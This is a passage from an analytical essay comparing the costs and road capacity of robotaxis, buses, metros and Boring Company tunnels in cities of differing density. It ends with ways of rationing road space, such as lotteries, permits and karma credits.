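| | 20,000 | $9.30 | Metro, $7.20 | Metro | Road space |
| Driving | 100 | $7.50 | Van, $5.90 to $7.80 | Too close to call | Cost of running a van |
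| | 2,000 | $7.50 | Bus, $5.20 | Bus | Passengers per bus |
| | 20,000 | $7.50 | Metro, $6.80 | Metro | Road space |
| Vehicles and energy too | 100 | $1.70 | Bus, $3.70 | Cars | Travel time |
| | 2,000 | $1.70 | Bus, $3.70 | Cars, if the road has room | Number of lanes |
| | 20,000 | $1.70 | Metro, $5.10 | Metro, unless car tunnels are very cheap | Road space |
| Construction too | 100 | $1.70 | Bus, $3.70 | Cars | Travel time |
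| | 2,000 | $1.70 | Bus, $3.70 | Cars | Number of tunnels |
| | 20,000 | $1.70 | Metro, $3.70 | Cars, if enough tunnels and stations fit | Room for entrances |

The car figures leave out traffic delay, so in the busiest place they describe a trip that most people could not make.

At today's costs, the bus in the quietest place costs $4.70 a person to provide, and the robotaxi costs $7.60. But the bus comes only twice an hour, and the robotaxi saves 20 minutes. If the fare equals the cost, anyone who values their time above about $9 an hour is better off in the robotaxi. At Tesla's average fare in San Francisco, that threshold would rise to $20 an hour, and at Waymo's the bus would be clearly better.

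As passenger numbers grow, buses run more often and fill up, and they become cheaper than robotaxis at about 300 people an hour. If driving labour were free, that threshold would fall to about 210 for full-sized buses, because drivers make up a much larger share of a bus's cost than remote supervisors do of a robotaxi's. Small driverless vans could lower it further. In Tirachini and Antoniou's figures for Munich, a driverless van costs about a quarter as much per hour as a driverless bus and a third more than a driverless car. Scaling down from Pittsburgh's bus costs gives $7.80 a trip with six people in each van, while scaling up from Waymo's car costs gives $5.90. The lower figure leaves out most of an agency's overheads, so either vans or robotaxis could be cheaper in the quietest place.

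### When cars cost almost nothing

Once vehicles and energy are nearly free, the car's advantage over the bus is six minutes, worth $2 a trip. In the middle place, the car keeps that advantage only if the road has room for everyone who wants to travel by car. Suppose the road has one lane for cars and one for buses, and everyone starts out on the bus. People switch to cars until traffic delays each car by six minutes. A car trip then takes as long as a bus trip, so switching has saved no one any time. A congestion charge could prevent this.

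Cheaper rides also give people less reason to share them. If two strangers split a five-mile ride, each saves half the fare but might lose five minutes, worth $1.67, to the detour. At $2.19 a mile, the estimated cost of running a Waymo with a rider aboard, each would save about $5.50. Below 67 cents a mile, each would save less than the five minutes are worth. People share little even at today's prices. Abdelhalim sees Waymo's steady 1.4 passengers a trip as a sign of this, and cites earlier research suggesting that automation is unlikely to change it.

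Falling prices also make owning a car more attractive relative to hailing one, for a similar reason. Suppose someone travels 3,000 miles a year in 600 trips. At the fare forecast for 2035, hailing costs $3,900 a year, about $4,500 less than the $8,400 cost of owning a new car. Waiting five minutes for each of 600 robotaxis takes 50 hours, worth $1,000, so hailing is still the better choice. If every price fell by 90%, hailing would save only $450, and this person would buy a car to avoid the wait. They would switch once prices fell below about 22% of the 2035 forecast. The break-even mileage on money alone would not change, because the costs of owning and hailing fall by the same proportion.

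Parking could keep hailing attractive in city centres. A garage at $200 a month costs $2,400 a year, which is more than the time spent waiting for hailed cars is worth, and cheap manufacturing would not make land in the centre cheaper. But nearly free energy would remove most of the cost of sending a self-driving car home. If the 20,000 people in the busiest place came in their own cars, with 1.4 in each, about 14,300 cars would arrive in an hour. Parking them downtown at 300 square feet each, including aisles, would take almost 100 acres of floor. Sending them home would fill the outbound lanes with empty cars, and they would all have to return in the evening.

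### Cars in tunnels

Walker argues that new technology cannot change the geometry of a dense city. This argument still holds if driving and cars become free, but cheap tunnels could weaken it.

The Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunnelling firm, already runs cars underground in Las Vegas in a system called the Loop. The company says the original section, at the city's convention centre, cost about $47 million for 1.7 miles of tunnel and three stations, or $28 million a mile. That section has carried more than 4,500 passengers in an hour. In its first six weeks, the busiest hour had 1,355, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Vegas Loop’s ride times, capacity not a problem, says LVCVA*.

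The figure of 4,500 passengers an hour covers the whole system. If half the passengers went each way and all passed the same point, one tunnel carried 2,250 people an hour, slightly fewer than a lane of robotaxis averaging 1.4 people each. The busiest of the three places would need nine such tunnels in each direction.

Trains on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan Line hold 2,500 people and come every two minutes, which allows 75,000 passengers an hour in each direction, according to MTR's *A Service of World-class Quality*. That figure is probably too high in practice. The trains are designed for six standing passengers per square metre, and Hong Kong Free Press (2016) reported that people no longer crowd in so tightly. At four per square metre, the line would carry roughly 50,000, which is still as many as 22 Loop tunnels would carry.

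The Loop's tunnels are so cheap that the total costs differ less than the capacities do. Eighteen tunnels, each five miles long, would cost about $2.5 billion at the Las Vegas price. Five miles of metro would cost $2 billion at the international average, or about $0.5 billion at the price of the cheapest fully underground line in the Transit Costs Project's data, in Catania, Italy. It would cost far more in New York, where the first phase of the Second Avenue Subway cost $2.5 billion a mile and the second may cost over $4 billion a mile, according to Bloomberg Law's *41-Mile Subway Expansion Plan Offers Alternative to Free Buses* (2026).

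At the Las Vegas price, tunnels add about $1.70 to each car trip in the busiest place. At today's vehicle costs, a car trip then costs $11 and a metro trip $7.20. If vehicles and energy were free, the car trip would cost $3.40 and the metro trip $5.10. Cars would remain cheaper as long as each tunnel cost less than about $55 million a mile, twice the Las Vegas price, and the city had room for 18 tunnels. This is the strongest result for cars in the comparison, but it depends on building at the Las Vegas price under a dense city centre.

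There are two reasons to doubt that price. Nevada regulators accused the company of nearly 800 environmental violations in two years, including digging without approval (Figler, 2025, *Elon Musk’s Boring Co. Accused of Nearly 800 Environmental Violations*). The maximum fine of just over $3 million would hardly affect the cost per mile, but following the rules might slow the digging. Alon Levy also argued in *Elon Musk’s Ideas About Transportation are Boring* (Pedestrian Observations, 2017) that boring is a small part of what a city tunnel costs. New York spent about $10 billion on a project with 2.2 kilometres of new tunnel, but boring the two kilometres in Manhattan cost little more than $400 million. Much of the rest went on a station cavern, ventilation and other structures.

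Levy doubted that Musk could reach his goal of about $60 million a kilometre. The Loop cost $17 million per kilometre of tunnel, so Levy was too pessimistic about the cost of a small system. His other objection still applies to a large system, where cars that stop underground need separate tunnels to speed up and slow down, and changing between routes requires junctions on several levels.

### The same comparison in Dubai

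Dubai is planning a Loop while it builds the metro's Blue Line. The Loop would have 22.2 kilometres of route and 19 stations, and would carry about 30,000 passengers a day, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA signs agreement with The Boring Company* (2026). A year earlier, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends MoU signing between RTA and The Boring Company* (2025) described a plan for 17 kilometres and more than 20,000 passengers an hour. If a tenth of each day's passengers travel in the busiest hour, the current plan provides for about 3,000 in that hour.

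The Blue Line will have 30 kilometres of track, partly on viaducts. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid lays foundation stone for Dubai Metro Blue Line* forecasts 320,000 passengers a day in 2040. MEED gives the Loop's cost as $545 million, and Zawya gives the Blue Line's as $5.6 billion. The table also includes a 12-kilometre road project that Dubai Media Office describes.

| | Cost per kilometre | Daily use | Cost per daily trip |
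|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai Loop | $25 million | 30,000 (capacity) | $18,200 |
| Blue Line | $187 million | 320,000 (2040 forecast) | $17,500 |
| Latifa bint Hamdan road | $45 million | 130,000 (capacity) | $4,200 |

The metro costs more than seven times as much per kilometre as the Loop but about the same per passenger. If the metro carried its maximum of 850,000 passengers a day, its cost per passenger would fall to $6,600. The road is cheapest because most of it is on the surface, which is possible only where a city has spare land. These totals may not include the same items, and the trips differ in length, so small differences in cost mean little.

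### Getting in and out

The entrances are the hardest part of putting cars underground. One Blue Line station has a planned capacity of 160,000 passengers a day, more than five times the capacity of Dubai's whole Loop.

If the three original Las Vegas stations handled the 4,500-passenger peak, about 1,500 people an hour got out at each. The 20,000 people arriving in the busiest place would need about 13 such stations. The Boring Company forecasts 120,000 passengers an hour for its approved citywide network in Las Vegas. That total covers 104 stations, or about 1,150 passengers each, so it isn't comparable to the capacity of a single metro line. The number of approved stations has since grown to 123, though Las Vegas still has the company's only working system, according to Lambert (2026), in *Elon Musk's Boring Company raises $3B at $23B valuation, led by UAE*.

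Thirteen stations would be possible if digging cost almost nothing, but it would be hard to fit them all, with their ramps and lifts, under the same few blocks. Induced travel would also add to demand. If demand doubled, the cars would need 18 tunnels each way, while one busy metro line could absorb the increase.

Walker was unimpressed by the Loop when he rode it in January 2025. In Human Transit's *A Ride on Elon’s “Vegas Loop” Did Not Change My Mind*, he describes waiting underground for more than a minute while an oncoming car left a tunnel shared by both directions. He thought the station looked like a row of Ubers at the kerb of a parking garage. Still, the trip took four minutes, and one of his readers estimated that it would take 10 minutes by road and more than 30 by public transport, most of it walking.

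He also worried that a web of small tunnels would block a proper subway later. Other readers pointed out that the Loop's tunnels, which Walker thought far too small for public transport, are about as wide as those of London's deep Tube lines. One of those lines, the Victoria, carries 25,000 people an hour. A city that built small tunnels with gentle curves and long enough stations could start with cars and change to trains if the cars filled up.

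Cheap construction would help the metro too. More stations would shorten walks, and extra tracks would let some trains skip stops. If these changes saved half of the ten minutes that passengers lose to walking and stops, the car's advantage would shrink from six minutes to one.

### How far load and flow change the result

The number of lanes the busiest place would need depends on the average load and the number of cars a lane can carry. Both figures are uncertain, so the table shows the result under different assumptions.

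| Average load | 1,900 cars an hour | 2,530 (a third more) | 7,600 (four times as many) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 14 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Waymo had a load of about 0.5 in its first month of commercial service in California. A load of 1.4 is possible in the busier direction if all the empty cars are going the other way, and a load of 4 would require strangers to share a car.

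The figures for the middle place are a tenth of those in the table, so it needs between a fraction of a lane and about two lanes. Whether cars fit there depends on the road. The quietest place needs at most about a tenth of a lane under any of these assumptions, so road space does not limit cars there. In the busiest place, private rides fit into two lanes only with four times the flow and no empty cars in the busier direction. Traffic lights would double the space needed to almost four lanes.

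At today's costs, robotaxis would be cheaper than buses in the middle place if their average load rose above about 1.0 passengers. With free driving, they would need 1.25. But if the cars had passengers both ways, the buses probably would too. With full buses in both directions, a bus trip would cost about $5.60 today and a robotaxi trip with an average load of 1.4 would cost $5.70, so the choice would depend on traffic.

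### If fixed working hours end

If automation ended most fixed working hours and people spread their trips across the day, cars would gain more than trains because cars need much more space per passenger.

In the busiest place, 200,000 people travel each day, half in each direction. If they spread out evenly over 16 hours, the flow would be 6,250 an hour each way instead of 20,000, and cars would need 4.4 lanes instead of 14. With passengers in both directions and almost no empty miles, they might need only 2.3. A busway could also carry this even flow, so a city without a metro might no longer need to build a metro. The middle place would need less than half a lane, so cars could easily replace the bus there. If the peak fell by only a third, roughly the drop implied by Millard-Ball's San Francisco data, the busiest place would still need more than nine lanes.

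Partly flattening the peak may do very little to shorten queues. *CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) models 9,000 commuters who drive through a bottleneck that lets 60 cars through a minute. If all of them want to arrive at the same time, they queue for 37.5 minutes on average. If half want to arrive an hour earlier than the rest, the average falls to about 29 minutes. But if only a fifth want to arrive earlier, it stays at 37.5, because their shorter queues offset everyone else's longer ones. The bottleneck needs two and a half hours to let everyone through, so the queue disappears only if people's preferred arrival times are spread over at least that long.

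### Sharing the road when money no longer does it

A congestion charge works only if some people would rather keep their money than pay to drive. If everyone had plenty of money and little to spend it on, a charge would deter few people. Voters might also reject a charge while incomes were still very unequal. In either case, a city would need another way to decide who drives.

Suppose the busiest place has three clear lanes for cars. They can carry 4,275 of the 20,000 people who want to travel each hour, and everyone else takes the metro. A car saves six minutes. On four days out of five, a traveller values those minutes at only $1, but on the fifth the traveller is in a hurry and values them at $6, an average of $2. (Elokda and colleagues use the same pattern of urgency in most of their tests.)

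With open access, a **queue** grows until the car takes as long as the metro. Nobody gains anything, however urgent the trip.

A **lottery** avoids the queue by admitting only as many cars as the road can carry. The winners save time worth an average of $2 each, or $8,550 an hour in all, but most of them are not in a hurry. If the road went first to the 4,000 people in a hurry, the time saved would be worth about $24,300, almost three times as much. The difference would be much smaller where most people could drive anyway.

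The city cannot rely on asking people how urgent their trips are, because everyone would claim to be in a hurry. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1980 theorem showing that when people choose only once and no money changes hands, any rule that wastes nothing and gives nobody a reason to lie amounts to a random draw.

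**Equal permits** rely on the fact that most people travel again tomorrow. If each person gets permits to drive for about one trip in five, most will save them for days when they are in a hurry. No one has to prove to the city that a trip is urgent, because using a permit today means not having it later. The weakness is that many people can be in a hurry on the same day, for example when it rains or a big event is on, and more will then want to drive than the road can carry.

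*CARMA* deals with this by having people bid credits, called karma, for a place in a fast lane that never jams. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, and people may not sell them. The highest bidders get in, and the system shares out the credits they spend among everyone. In the model, the scheme cut average queuing by about 20%, as much as the best possible toll on the same lane.

The two methods differed in who benefited. When a fifth of the commuters had high incomes, the toll gave them the entire fast lane, and the others queued for 37 minutes on average, no better than with no policy. With karma, both groups waited equally long on average. These results come from a simulation in which everyone plans ahead sensibly, and Elokda and colleagues admit that bidding is harder to run and less intuitive than a toll. The scheme also needs a limit on how much karma people can save. In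 one test, people who travelled when the road was empty never had to bid, and without a limit they would have ended up with nearly all the karma.

Permits should be issued to people, not cars. Some Chinese cities restrict driving by number plate, and richer residents responded by buying extra cars. If cars were nearly free, everybody could do the same.

**Bookings** can determine when each car travels. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) describes junctions where each self-driving car sends a computer a request for the space and time it needs to cross. A city could extend this to whole trips and tell people before they leave home when the road will have room. But if bookings were first come, first served, people's software would reserve every good time immediately, whether or not they meant to travel. The city would still need permits or a lottery to decide who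 could book.
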